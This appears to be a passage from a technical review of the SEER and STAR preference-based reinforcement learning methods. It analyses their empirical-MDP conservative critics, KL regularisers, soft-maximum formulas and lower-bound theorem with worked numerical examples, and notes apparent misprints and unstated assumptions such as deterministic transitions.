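### Solving the problem that the data describe

The graph describes a complete decision problem, with its own states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process (MDP), and one built from recorded counts an empirical MDP. Empirical MDPs are also used outside preference learning. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from counts to evaluate a policy offline, and uses the MDP to generate new trajectories.

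SEER took the idea from work by two of its co-authors, Hongming Zhang and Bo Xu. *Replay Memory as An Empirical MDP* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CEER, which solves the empirical MDP by dynamic programming and uses the solution to regularise both the values and the policy of an ordinary learning algorithm. The improvement over the ordinary algorithm correlated strongly with memory density, a measure of the graph's quality that the paper also introduced. Zhang and colleagues report that even at low density, the estimate helped the agent avoid "suicidal actions". The method's code repository (initial-h, 2023) lists Sokoban, Minigrid and MinAtar as test environments, all small grid worlds where exact states can recur.

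A year later came a more general framework, EMIT, and a theory to go with it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Exploiting the Replay Memory Before Exploring the Environment* (2024), define the empirical MDP by giving every unrecorded state-action pair a reward of minus infinity. They then compare ordinary Bellman updates with updates restricted to recorded actions, for a finite table of states and actions:

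- With incomplete data, the ordinary update need not converge to the right values for the real task or for the empirical one. The uncorrected values of missing pairs enter the targets of recorded ones.
- The restricted update converges to a single solution. If the data contain an optimal trajectory for the real task, an agent that starts on it and takes the highest-valued recorded actions will behave optimally.
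- If transitions are deterministic, adding data can raise the restricted values but never lower them, because each maximum then covers at least as many actions as before.

The third result requires each dataset to contain all the earlier ones. A buffer of fixed size can break this condition by discarding the only record of a good action. SEER's reported settings mostly avoid the problem, since its buffer holds a million transitions and training lasts a million steps. Relabelling breaks the condition in another way. Zhang's group assumed a fixed reward, but in preference-based learning new data come with a new r̂, and Q̂ falls wherever the new r̂ is lower.

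A grid with a cliff along one edge illustrates the first two results. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling gives −1. One dataset contained the best action in every state but lacked some of the bad ones. A neural network trained on this dataset with restricted updates learned the optimal values, but one trained with ordinary updates did not. The missing bad actions were enough to make the second network's policy choose wrong actions in some states.

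Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found that an agent did far worse when it learned from another agent's data without acting. In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran TD3 on HalfCheetah and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on the video game Breakout. In each case, a second agent learned from the same data with restricted updates, without ever acting, and did as well as or better than the agent that had collected the data. Much of the damage in the older experiment therefore probably came from estimating the values of actions that were not in the data, and less from not acting.

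Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that acts on the restricted values, Q̂, alone. On their tasks it did worse than EMIT, which learns both restricted and ordinary values. They attribute the difference to exploration, since a policy based on Q̂ cannot find good actions missing from the data. EMIT therefore uses the ordinary critic to guide behaviour and Q̂ to correct it, which roughly doubles the computing time. SEER and STAR use the two sets of values in the same roles, though they restrain the agent in a different way.

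### How much support one visit gives

The algorithm adds an action to ∂A(s) the first time the agent tries it, so Q̂ can include state-action pairs visited only once, although Bai and colleagues describe the pairs it uses as "well-supported". Visit counts affect only the ratios in p̂. An action that led to a good state in its only attempt therefore gets the same estimated probability, 1, as an action that did so in all of a hundred attempts.

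Restricting the maximum to tried actions does no harm in a deterministic puzzle, because one attempt shows where an action leads. In a random environment, it can make Q̂ too high. Suppose a state offers five actions, each with a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the agent has tried each action once. Each action's true value is 0.1 before discounting. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in which case the maximum is 1. The expected maximum is therefore 0.41, about four times the true value. The restriction removes errors about untried actions, but the maximum still favours tried actions that happened to succeed.

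Requiring a minimum number of visits would reduce this error, as would lowering the estimated value of rarely tried actions. Either would make "well-supported" more accurate, but would also ignore or discount good actions that the agent has only just discovered. SEER and STAR do neither. Their theorem that Q̂ is a lower bound assumes the true transition probabilities, so it does not cover estimates based on a few lucky outcomes.

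Q̂ also protects no better against a wrong r̂ than TD3's second critic does. On the task Cheetah Run, SEER's teacher compared 100 pairs of 50-step segments, so at most 10,000 steps were labelled in a buffer that can hold a million. If r̂ gives the last step of the route through u a reward of 0.5 when the person's own reward would be 0.2, Q̂ values M at 0.45 instead of 0.18, and both critics value M above L although the person would prefer L.

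### Pulling the main critic towards the cautious values

With discrete actions, SEER turns each set of values into a policy by the softmax function, which gives every action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The reference policy π̂ uses Q̂, and the policy π uses Qθ:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\hat Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\in\partial A(s)} e^{\hat Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\in\partial A(s)} e^{Q_\theta(s,b)}}$$

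Both sums run over tried actions only. Read literally, an agent acting on this π could never try anything new, so the restriction makes sense for the penalty but not for choosing actions during exploration. The main critic's loss adds the KL divergence between the two policies to the usual squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a) - y)^2\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big], \qquad y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

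The weight η sets the strength of the restraint. The maximum in y covers every action, so the main critic's targets still depend on estimated values for untried actions.

In s0, the reference policy gives M a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)), or about 0.51, because 0.45 exceeds 0.40 by only 0.05. The main critic's gap is 0.41, which gives M a probability of 0.60. The divergence is

$$0.60\,\log\frac{0.60}{0.51} + 0.40\,\log\frac{0.40}{0.49} \approx 0.016$$

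using unrounded probabilities. This looks tiny beside the disagreement of 0.36 between the two values of M, because softmax policies built from small value differences are all close to uniform. The penalty's effect on training depends on its slope and on η. If the buffer contains L and M equally often, a table of values with its target for M fixed at 0.81 can balance the two parts of the loss exactly:

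| | Value of M | Value of L | Gap | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative estimate | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Main critic, no penalty | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Main critic, η = 6 (SEER) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Main critic, η = 0.1 (STAR) | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

In this example, the penalty closes about three quarters of the excess gap with SEER's weight of 6 but has almost no effect with STAR's weight of 0.1. The divergence would matter more if the values differed more, but the choice of weight evidently changes the method a great deal.

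The penalty also raises the value of L from 0.40 to 0.53, even though L's reward is known exactly. It lowers one value and raises the other by the same amount because the divergence depends only on the differences between values. If the main critic overestimated both tried actions by 10, the action probabilities and the penalty would stay the same. The penalty can therefore reduce overestimation only where some tried actions are overestimated more than others. Earlier states still benefit, because the value of a state that leads to s0 is now learned from a best value of 0.68 instead of 0.81.

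The penalty is zero at s1, where the inflated value originates, because u is the only action tried there and a softmax over one action always gives it a probability of 1. Nothing lowers the value of 0.9 for v, so an agent that reaches s1 and acts greedily will choose v. This is harmless if the agent can take the action and correct the value. The discrete method's restraint mainly affects how the agent ranks actions it has already tried.

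The same reasoning explains why graph density could matter so much for this kind of penalty. When each layout of a puzzle appears only once, much of the graph consists of separate chains in which each state has a single tried action, so the divergence is zero along them. Zhang and colleagues say that CEER works only when the graph is dense, whereas the earlier paper reported some benefit at low density. That benefit may come from CEER's regulariser on values, which SEER and STAR lack, because a penalty on values can act even where only one action has been recorded.

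EMIT uses a penalty of this second kind. It adds α times the squared difference between Qθ and Q̂ on recorded pairs to the critic's loss. With α = 0.5, the largest setting that Zhang's group tried, the value of M in the example would settle at (0.81 + 0.5 × 0.45)/1.5 = 0.69, and L would stay at 0.40. The squared error would also penalise an overestimate of 10 shared by all actions, so it is better suited to correcting the level of the values. The KL divergence is better when Q̂ ranks actions well but has the wrong level, because it does not constrain the level of the main critic's values.

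EMIT also uses the disagreement between Qθ and Q̂ to encourage exploration, whereas SEER and STAR use it only to restrain the policy. When the agent acts, EMIT adds the absolute difference between Qθ and Q̂ to each action's value as a bonus. At s0 the bonus for M would be 0.36 before any regularisation, which would make the agent more likely to visit s1 and find out about v.

### A second critic for continuous actions

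When states and actions are real-valued, every recorded pair is likely to be unique, so a graph of these pairs would consist of unconnected chains. Bai and colleagues mention that robotic and game-playing systems have often divided continuous actions into a finite set. Dividing the actions alone would not connect the chains, because the states would still not recur. SEER and STAR instead train another neural network, Qξ, as the conservative estimate.

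The network needs a substitute for the maximum over tried actions. The usual choice is a soft maximum, which in its standard form is

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[\exp(Q(s',a')/\beta)\big]$$

where the average runs over recorded actions in state s′ and β is a positive number. When β is small, dividing by it magnifies the differences between the values, the largest exponential dominates the average, and the result approaches the highest value that the data contain. When β is large, the exponentials are almost linear, and the result approaches the mean. A more precise approximation for large β is the mean plus the variance of the values divided by 2β.

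If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 1, their soft maximum is 0.93 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1, and 0.52 at β = 6. The hyperparameter tables for SEER and STAR both give β = 6, so for values this close together the standard formula would hardly differ from an average. If the actions were worth 0 and 10, the result at β = 6 would be 6.9, between the mean of 5 and the maximum of 10. How cautious the estimate is therefore depends on the scale of the learned values as well as on β.

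Both papers, however, print a different formula:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\beta}\exp(Q_\xi)\Big] = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q_\xi)\big] - \beta\log\beta$$

In the printed formula, β divides the exponential instead of the value inside it. Bai and colleagues state that the result always falls as β rises, from the maximum as β goes to zero to the mean as β goes to infinity. None of this holds for the printed formula, whose result goes to zero as β goes to zero and to minus infinity as β goes to infinity. In the example with values of 0 and 1, the result is 0.29 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and −7.0 at β = 6.

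With β = 6, the printed formula would also make training unstable. Adding 1 to every value raises the formula's output by 6 and, with γ = 0.99, the next target by 5.94, so such an error would grow almost sixfold at each update. An ordinary target would multiply it by 0.99. Since the method evidently trained without diverging, the formula is probably a misprint of the standard form, repeated in the second paper.

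### Averaging over a single action

Correcting the formula leaves another difficulty. STAR trains Qξ on batches in which each transition comes with one next action, the action that the buffer recorded after it. The average of a single number is that number, and the logarithm then undoes the exponential:

$$\beta\log\exp\big(Q_\xi(s',a')/\beta\big) = Q_\xi(s',a')$$

The soft maximum disappears for every value of β, leaving the target r̂(s, a) + γQξ(s′, a′). This is the target used by SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the policy that generated the data. With a replay buffer, this behaviour policy is a mixture of all the agent's past policies, including the poor early ones.

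Suppose that in the two-state example the agent has also tried a third action in s1, w, which pays 0.1, and has taken it as often as u. A maximum over tried actions still gives s1 a value of 0.5 and M a value of 0.45. A critic that learns from one recorded action at a time gives s1 the average, 0.3, and M only 0.27. The reference policy then favours L, which is worth 0.4, even though the data contain a better route.

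Some offline algorithms approximate a maximum from single samples by changing the loss. Implicit Q-learning, which EMIT uses for its Q̂, weights the squared error by τ when the target is above the current estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the estimate settles at the average, so the method is the same as SARSA, as Zhang and colleagues point out. With τ = 0.9 and two equally common targets of 0 and 1, the estimate settles at 0.9. This works because the network's estimate combines many single samples, and each sample's weight depends on whether its target is above or below that estimate.

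SEER and STAR train Qξ with an ordinary squared error, which has no such effect. To compute a true soft maximum, they would need several recorded actions for each next state, or a network that supplied the average of the exponentials. The printed formula does not make clear how they compute it, because it averages over state-action pairs from the whole buffer, and an average over all states would give every transition the same future value. With one stored next action, the continuous method in effect regularises the policy towards the values of past behaviour. This is more pessimistic than using the graph's maximum whenever past behaviour included poor actions.

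### What the actor maximises

In the continuous method the penalty moves from the critic to the actor. The main critics train on the ordinary TD3 targets, and the actor tries to obtain high values from Qθ while staying near a reference policy proportional to exp(Qξ). Writing Z(s) for the constant that makes the reference probabilities add up to 1, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{e^{Q_\xi}}{Z}\Big) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\xi(s,a)\big] + \log Z(s)$$

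The first term is minus the entropy of the policy, H(π), a measure of how random its actions are. The last term does not depend on the policy. An actor that maximises Qθ minus η times the divergence is therefore maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a) + \eta\,Q_\xi(s,a)\big] + \eta\,H(\pi)$$

up to a constant. The regulariser amounts to a weighted vote between two critics, with a bonus for randomness. In SEER, where η is 6, Qξ has six times the weight of Qθ. In STAR, where η is 0.1, Qθ has ten times the weight of Qξ. Although the two papers describe the regulariser in nearly the same words, SEER's actor follows mainly the cautious critic and STAR's follows mainly the ordinary one.

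If the policy can take any form, the best one gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Qξ + Qθ/η). For the values in s0, this gives M a probability of 0.53 with SEER's setting and 0.98 with STAR's, while the cautious estimate alone gives 0.51. A smaller η restores the main critic's influence and makes the policy much less random.

Both papers print an objective with the wrong sign for restraining the policy. They add η times the divergence to Qθ and maximise the sum, which would reward the actor for moving away from the reference. The objective would also have no maximum, because a policy can make the divergence as large as it likes by concentrating on ever fewer actions. The surrounding text describes a pull towards the reference, so the plus sign is presumably a slip. The listings of STAR's algorithm have a different error, which is that they refer to the actor objective without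 any regulariser. STAR's scores fell when Bai and colleagues removed the policy regulariser, so the code they ran must have included one.

TD3's actor outputs a single action for each state, so its divergence from a smooth distribution over continuous actions is infinite. One way to make the penalty finite is to treat the actor's output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The entropy is then constant and can be dropped from the objective, so the actor maximises Qθ + ηQξ, averaged over the noise. If the actor learned its own variance, the entropy term would remain.

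Unlike the discrete version, this penalty can keep an overestimated value out of the main critic's targets without correcting it. This happens when Qξ steers the actor away from an action with an inflated Qθ. In the example, if the actor chose u in s1, M's target would be 0.45 instead of 0.81.

But this happens only if Qξ gives v a low enough value, and Qξ is trained without any information about v. The reference policy in the discrete method excludes untried actions, whereas exp(Qξ) in the continuous method assigns a probability to every action the actor might output, even those unlike anything in the buffer. Restricting the targets to recorded actions keeps errors about v from spreading through Qξ to earlier states, but Qξ can still be inaccurate at v itself, and the actor is trained to output actions for which the weighted sum of the two critics is high.

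Suppose Qξ correctly values u at 0.5 but extrapolates to 0.7 for v. With η = 6, the sum is 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.5 for u and 0.9 + 6 × 0.7 = 5.1 for v, so the cautious critic increases the untried action's lead. If Qξ had extrapolated to 0.3 instead, the sum for v would be 2.7 and the actor would choose u. With STAR's η of 0.1, even that lower value would give sums of 0.55 for u and 0.93 for v, and the actor would still choose v, the action the main critic rates higher. A large η strengthens the restraint when Qξ happens to be low at untried actions, but does more harm when Qξ is mistakenly high there.

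In offline training, where the agent cannot test a doubtful action, Bai and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Both papers extract the policy by advantage-weighted regression, which trains it to imitate recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. If the weight is the exponential of the advantage, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −1 counts about 0.37 times as much. Training never evaluates either critic on an action outside the data. The recorded actions therefore restrain the policy directly, whereas the online actor is restrained only by the extrapolations of Qξ.

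## What the lower-bound theorem proves and what it leaves out

Bai and colleagues call Q̂ conservative on the strength of a theorem that appears in both papers, as Theorem 3.1 in SEER and Theorem 4.1 in STAR. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions. Repeated updates bring the ordinary values to a limit Q\* and the restricted values to a limit Q̂\*, and for every state s and action a

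$$\hat Q^*(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a)$$

The two limits are equal if the data include every state-action pair. Both sides of the inequality use the same reward, which in preference-based learning is the learned reward r̂. Q\* therefore gives the best possible values under r̂, and these may not be the values a person would endorse.

In the two-state task, Q̂\* for action M is 0.45, because u, worth 0.5, is the only action the agent has tried in s1. If the untried action v is truly worth 0.9, Q\* for M is 0.81, so the bound holds and Q̂\* is well below Q\*. If v is worth 0.2, Q̂\* and Q\* are both 0.45. Equality therefore requires only that no untried action is better than the best tried one, so it can hold without full coverage.

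### The proof

The proof studies the graph's update with the true transition probabilities P in place of the estimated ones:

$$(\hat{\mathcal B}Q)(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\partial A(s')} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The proof first shows that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables of values closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most d for every state-action pair. In each next state, their highest values among the tried actions also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so after one update the tables differ by at most γd. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same limit, Q̂\*, from any starting table. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 10 falls to at most 3.7 after 100 updates of the whole table and to less than 0.07 after 500.

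A learning agent sees only one sampled next state at a time, so its targets are noisy. Bai and colleagues handle this with a standard result from stochastic approximation, the theory of iterative procedures that learn from noisy data. The noise averages out if each target is correct on average, its variance is bounded, and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate escape any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die away. A rate of 1/t at the t-th update has both properties.

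The comparison with Q\* takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the largest value of Q̂\* − Q\* over all pairs. Both limits include the same immediate reward, which cancels, so only the discounted next-state values can differ. A maximum over tried actions cannot exceed the maximum of the same table over all actions. In any next state, then, the restricted maximum exceeds the ordinary one by at most Δ, which gives

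$$\Delta \le \gamma\,\Delta$$

Since γ is less than 1, Δ cannot be positive, and the bound follows. When the agent has tried every action in every state, the two updates are identical and so are their limits.

### Counts instead of true probabilities

The argument is correct for the update it analyses, which uses the true transition probabilities, but SEER and STAR estimate those probabilities from counts. In SEER, Bai and colleagues state the theorem for the update with counts but use the true probabilities in the proof. STAR's statement refers only to an "in-distribution bootstrapping variant", which fits the proof better, but its algorithm still uses counts.

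A single lucky record can break the bound. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the agent has tried the action once and reached the good state, the estimated probability of that outcome is 1 and Q̂ is 0.9, ten times the true value.

This failure does not depend on missing actions. The action can be the only one available in its state, and the agent may have tried every action in both possible next states, for instance because some episodes start there. The condition for equality then holds, but Q̂ still exceeds Q\* by 0.81.

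Collecting more data reduces the size of such errors but makes small ones more common:

| Times the agent tried the action | Chance that Q̂ exceeds 0.09 | Standard deviation of Q̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 42% | 0.03 |

An estimate centred on the true value is too high about half the time, so no amount of data from a random environment makes Q̂ a reliable strict lower bound. The theorem's bound is also supposed to hold for every pair at once. If ten independent actions of this kind are each tried once, there is a 65% chance that Q̂ is too high for at least one of them.

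The proof's error is its assumption that sampled targets are correct on average. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) shows why this holds for fresh samples. Each next state is drawn from the true transition probabilities, so the average sampled update equals the exact one. When an agent replays a buffer, the average update instead reflects the transition frequencies recorded there. Experiments in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) traced the error that accumulates during replay to the mismatch between the buffer's distribution and the real task's.

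Fujimoto and colleagues had already stated, in their work on learning without exploration, that Q-learning with replay on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of the decision problem defined by the batch's transition counts. A policy's values in that problem are free of error under every reward function only if the transition frequencies in the batch match the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy uses. One record of each pair is enough in a deterministic task, but a stochastic task may require infinitely many.

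For deterministic tasks, the lower bound holds for the method with counts once its values have converged. The bound also follows from an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, which shows that new data can only raise the restricted values when transitions are deterministic. Adding every missing transition to the buffer would raise Q̂\* to Q\*, so Q̂\* must have started at or below Q\*. SEER and STAR reuse the idea but leave the assumption of determinism out of the theorem.

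The omission probably matters little for the simulated robots in STAR's experiments. Zhang and colleagues describe the dynamics of MuJoCo, a physics simulator, as deterministic. The omission would matter more for a real robot whose gripper sometimes slips.

### Endless updates and starting values

The stochastic approximation result also requires infinitely many updates of every state-action pair, but a buffer cannot supply updates for pairs the agent has never tried. To compute the theorem's Q̂\* for v in s1, the agent would need v's true reward and outcome, and it has recorded neither. Taken literally, the convergence conditions hold only if the agent has tried every pair, in which case Q̂\* equals Q\* and the inequality is trivial.

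Limiting the claim to recorded pairs fixes this problem, because their targets never use the value of v. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by proving convergence for the empirical MDP instead of the real task. Fujimoto and colleagues add a condition called coherence, which requires every recorded next state to have a recorded action unless the episode ends there. Complete trajectories satisfy this condition, but an unfinished episode does not, because its newest state has no recorded action and the maximum there is over an empty set until the agent acts again.

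Even when its limit is a lower bound, the estimate may exceed the true value before it converges. SEER and STAR give each new entry in the graph a value of 0, while r̂ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. For example, if a state's only action leads back to that state with a reward of −1, and γ = 0.99, the true value is −100. Starting from 0, Q̂ is −1 after one update and about −63 after a hundred.

A starting value of −100, the lowest possible, would prevent this. With exact probabilities, a table that lies below Q\* everywhere stays below it after a restricted update, so the bound would hold throughout training. However, the estimates for newly tried actions would be far too low until enough updates had produced realistic values for the states they lead to.

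Changes to r̂ also change the limit that Q̂ converges to. In SEER's settings, feedback comes every 2,000 steps and each graph update covers 32 states. If each step brings one update, the agent makes 64,000 single-state updates between feedback sessions, fewer than one per state in a graph of 100,000 states. Updating states in reverse order makes these updates more effective. But whenever a new r̂ assigns lower rewards, Q̂ starts the next round too high. The theorem describes where Q̂ will end up only once r̂ and the buffer stop changing.

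The learning rate must also shrink, which rarely happens in deep reinforcement learning. With a fixed rate, the estimates keep fluctuating. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that when the targets contain a maximum, the average of these estimates is at least as high as the optimal value, and strictly higher unless the order of averaging and taking the maximum makes no difference. The same argument applies to a maximum over tried actions, so an agent with complete coverage and unlimited fresh samples could still have restricted estimates that lie above Q\* on average. The graph avoids this problem because it averages recorded outcomes directly and needs no learning rate.

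### Neural networks and the soft maximum

The theorem does not cover networks, and SEER and STAR use one, Qξ, to estimate Q̂ for continuous actions. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but every update to a network changes the values of many state-action pairs, and the network may be unable to fit them all. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in s1, u with a reward of 0.5 and w with a reward of 0.1, and the network is too crude to tell them apart. With equal amounts of data on both, its best fit is 0.3 for each, which overestimates w even though the data about w are perfect.

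The soft maximum is less of an obstacle. In its standard form, it changes by at most d when the recorded values change by at most d, so the contraction argument still holds. It also never exceeds the largest recorded value, so the comparison with Q\* holds too. Bai and colleagues could therefore have extended the theorem to a soft maximum in a finite table.

The misprinted formula would not allow this, because with β = 6 and two actions each worth 5, it gives about 19, far above the maximum. If the code uses the standard form, the remaining gap comes from the network.

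### Which value the theorem bounds

Past behaviour and the best recorded action are two ends of a range. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, define an update that covers everything in between. It samples N actions from the behaviour policy μ and uses the highest of their values in the target. With N = 1 this evaluates μ. As N grows, the limit approaches the best value attainable with actions that μ sometimes takes, provided that the probability of choosing an optimal one among them never gets arbitrarily close to zero. They prove that a larger N never lowers the values. With exact transition probabilities, then,

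$$Q^\mu \;\le\; Q^N_\mu \;\le\; \hat Q^* \;\le\; Q^*$$

If past policies took u and w equally often in s1, the values are as follows:

| Actions sampled per target | Value of s1 | Value of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (behaviour policy) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| No limit (Q̂\*) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

All four estimates of M are lower bounds on its optimal value, but the first two rank M below L, which is worth 0.4, and the last two rank it above. A theorem that guarantees only a lower bound is consistent with either ranking. Ghasemipour and colleagues also bound the loss from using a small N. At any state-action pair, this loss is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest shortfall in any single state, where the shortfall is the difference between the highest value among supported actions and the expected highest value among N sampled actions. The factor is 9 for γ = 0.9 and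 99 for γ = 0.99. In their benchmark tests, surprisingly small changes to the behaviour policy were enough for good performance.

The value of the agent's *current* policy has no fixed place in this order. *Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it between the value of past behaviour and Q̂\*, but each bound needs a condition. The value is at most Q̂\* if the policy uses only recorded actions. If the policy chooses the unrecorded action v, and v is truly worth 0.9, M is worth 0.81 under that policy, which is above Q̂\*. The value is at least that of past behaviour if the policy improves on past behaviour. A policy that always chooses w in s1 makes M worth only 0.09, below the 0.27 that past behaviour achieved.

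Q̂\* can therefore overestimate the return the agent will actually obtain. If the agent always chooses w, the "conservative" value of M, 0.45, is five times the agent's return. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent could obtain 0.45 by choosing the best recorded action. But the theorem doesn't rule out overestimation in the usual sense, in which a critic's value exceeds the return of the policy being followed. Conservative Q-Learning, an offline algorithm, is designed to bound the value of the current policy instead.

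The theorem also does not show that Q̂ is below the main critic Qθ. It compares Q̂\* with Q\*, and Qθ may not converge to Q\* when the data are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues compared value estimates with discounted returns on HalfCheetah. TD3's paired critics underestimated the returns, and the restricted estimate was much more accurate because it was less pessimistic.

### From the learned reward to the human reward

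A person cares about values under the human reward r, and the theorem contains only r̂. Suppose r̂ never exceeds r by more than ε at any step. The learned return of any policy can then exceed its human return by at most

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This also applies to the policy that is best under r̂, whose human return cannot exceed the human optimum. Using subscripts for the reward behind each value, and combining this result with the theorem, gives

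$$\hat Q^*_{\hat r}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*_{\hat r}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*_{r}(s,a) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The second inequality also follows from a general lemma in *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018). The lemma bounds the gap between two sets of optimal values by the difference that one update creates between them, divided by 1 − γ. Here that difference is at most ε, because only the rewards differ.

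With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the "lower bound" can lie 10 above the human optimum. The gap is this large exactly when the task never ends, the agent has tried everything, and r̂ is 0.1 too high at every step. The error is then the same for all actions, so it does no harm. Errors confined to some actions are more dangerous, even in short tasks, as when an inflated reward for u made both critics rank M above L.

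Because the restricted maximum excludes untried actions, r̂'s errors on those actions cannot inflate the value Q̂ assigns to a recorded pair. The ε in the inequality therefore only needs to account for errors on recorded pairs. But most recorded steps have no label of their own, and comparisons may cover the buffer poorly even when experience covers it well.

The comparisons do not determine ε either, because they constrain only differences between summed rewards. The only bound on ε that is always available comes from the range of r̂, which is −1 to 1. If human rewards also lie in this range, ε is at most 2, and the formula allows an error of 200. This excludes nothing, because all values lie between −100 and 100. Some methods also account for uncertainty about the reward, but their guarantees need statistical assumptions about the labels that are not part of the theorem in SEER and STAR.

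A bound for the method as it actually runs would have to include the error from counts as well. Let τ be the largest amount, over recorded pairs, by which the counts overstate the discounted average of the best next-state values under r. Once updates have converged, the lemma's reasoning gives

$$\hat Q(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*_r(s,a) + \frac{\epsilon+\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

for every recorded pair. In the example with one lucky record and a perfect r̂, τ is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which is exactly the overestimate. The division by 1 − γ allows for the same bad luck at every later step.

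Statistical methods can bound τ, but a tight bound takes a lot of data. Suppose next-state values lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent has tried each of 1,000 recorded pairs 100 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, then bounds τ at about 0.20 with 95% probability. Dividing by 1 − γ gives an allowance of 2.0, twice the highest possible next-state value. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 10,000 attempts at each pair. Subtracting the allowance from Q̂ would give a lower bound with high probability, but with realistic amounts of data the bound would often be too low to be useful.

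### Whether a useful restraint has to be a bound

In defence of SEER and STAR, the theorem's limits may not matter much in practice, because an estimate can usefully restrain the agent without being a strict lower bound. For example, the discrete penalty doesn't change when every action's value shifts by the same amount. If Q̂ were 10 too high for every action, it would violate the bound everywhere but still produce exactly the right reference policy.

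By the same reasoning, satisfying the bound doesn't make the restraint useful. Suppose v is worth 0.9 and the agent has tried only w in s1. Q̂ assigns 0.09 to M and 0.4 to L, and neither estimate exceeds the action's optimal value. But M's optimal value is 0.81, so the reference policy favours the worse action, and an agent that follows it is less likely to discover v.

Some experimental evidence also supports the reply. When Bai and colleagues removed STAR's policy regulariser but kept its modified reward loss, the return on Cheetah Run fell from 713.5 to 579.7, and success at opening a simulated window fell from 65.0% to 41.2%. On Cheetah Run, STAR's value estimates exceeded the current policy's true discounted return by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier preference-based methods. These results suggest that the regulariser helps, but the theorem does not explain why. It does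 not cover the current policy or the true reward, which the overestimation result concerns.

To support the claim that Q̂ is a good restraint, a theorem or experiment would have to show that Q̂ ranks actions well. In the states the agent visits, Q̂ would have to estimate the difference between two actions' values more accurately than Qθ does, at least where the two critics disagree. Both critics may make the same ranking error if r̂ is wrong, so their rankings should be compared with the person's or, in a simulation, with the ranking under the true reward.

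A guarantee about the policy itself would be stronger. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic tasks with coherent data, an agent that follows the restricted values does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Their result assumes that the reward is right and that the agent follows only the restricted values. SEER and STAR combine those values with the main critic's, so a policy guarantee for them would require a proof that the combined policy earns at least as much human reward as past behaviour, or as the same agent without the penalty.

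Researchers could test this directly on a small task with random transitions. They could compute Q\* exactly under a known reward, fit r̂ to simulated comparisons, and record how often Q̂ exceeds Q\* and how often it ranks two actions wrongly. They could also vary the number of comparisons and the number of visits separately to find out whether the error in r̂ or the error in the counts misleads the agent more.

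## Lowering the value of untried actions inside the critic

SEER and STAR let the main critic overrate an untried action and use a second, cautious set of values to hold the policy back. Other methods build the caution into the critic's own training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) supports this approach with an experiment on BEAR, an offline method whose constraint is meant to keep the policy near the data but does not correct the critic. BEAR was trained on recordings of an expert controlling the simulated hopper. The best of a sample of random actions came to have a higher value than the recorded ones. The gap kept growing, and the policy eventually got worse.

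### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's usual squared error. Let μ(a|s) be the fraction of recorded visits to state s in which the agent took action a, and y the Bellman target for the policy π. The loss is

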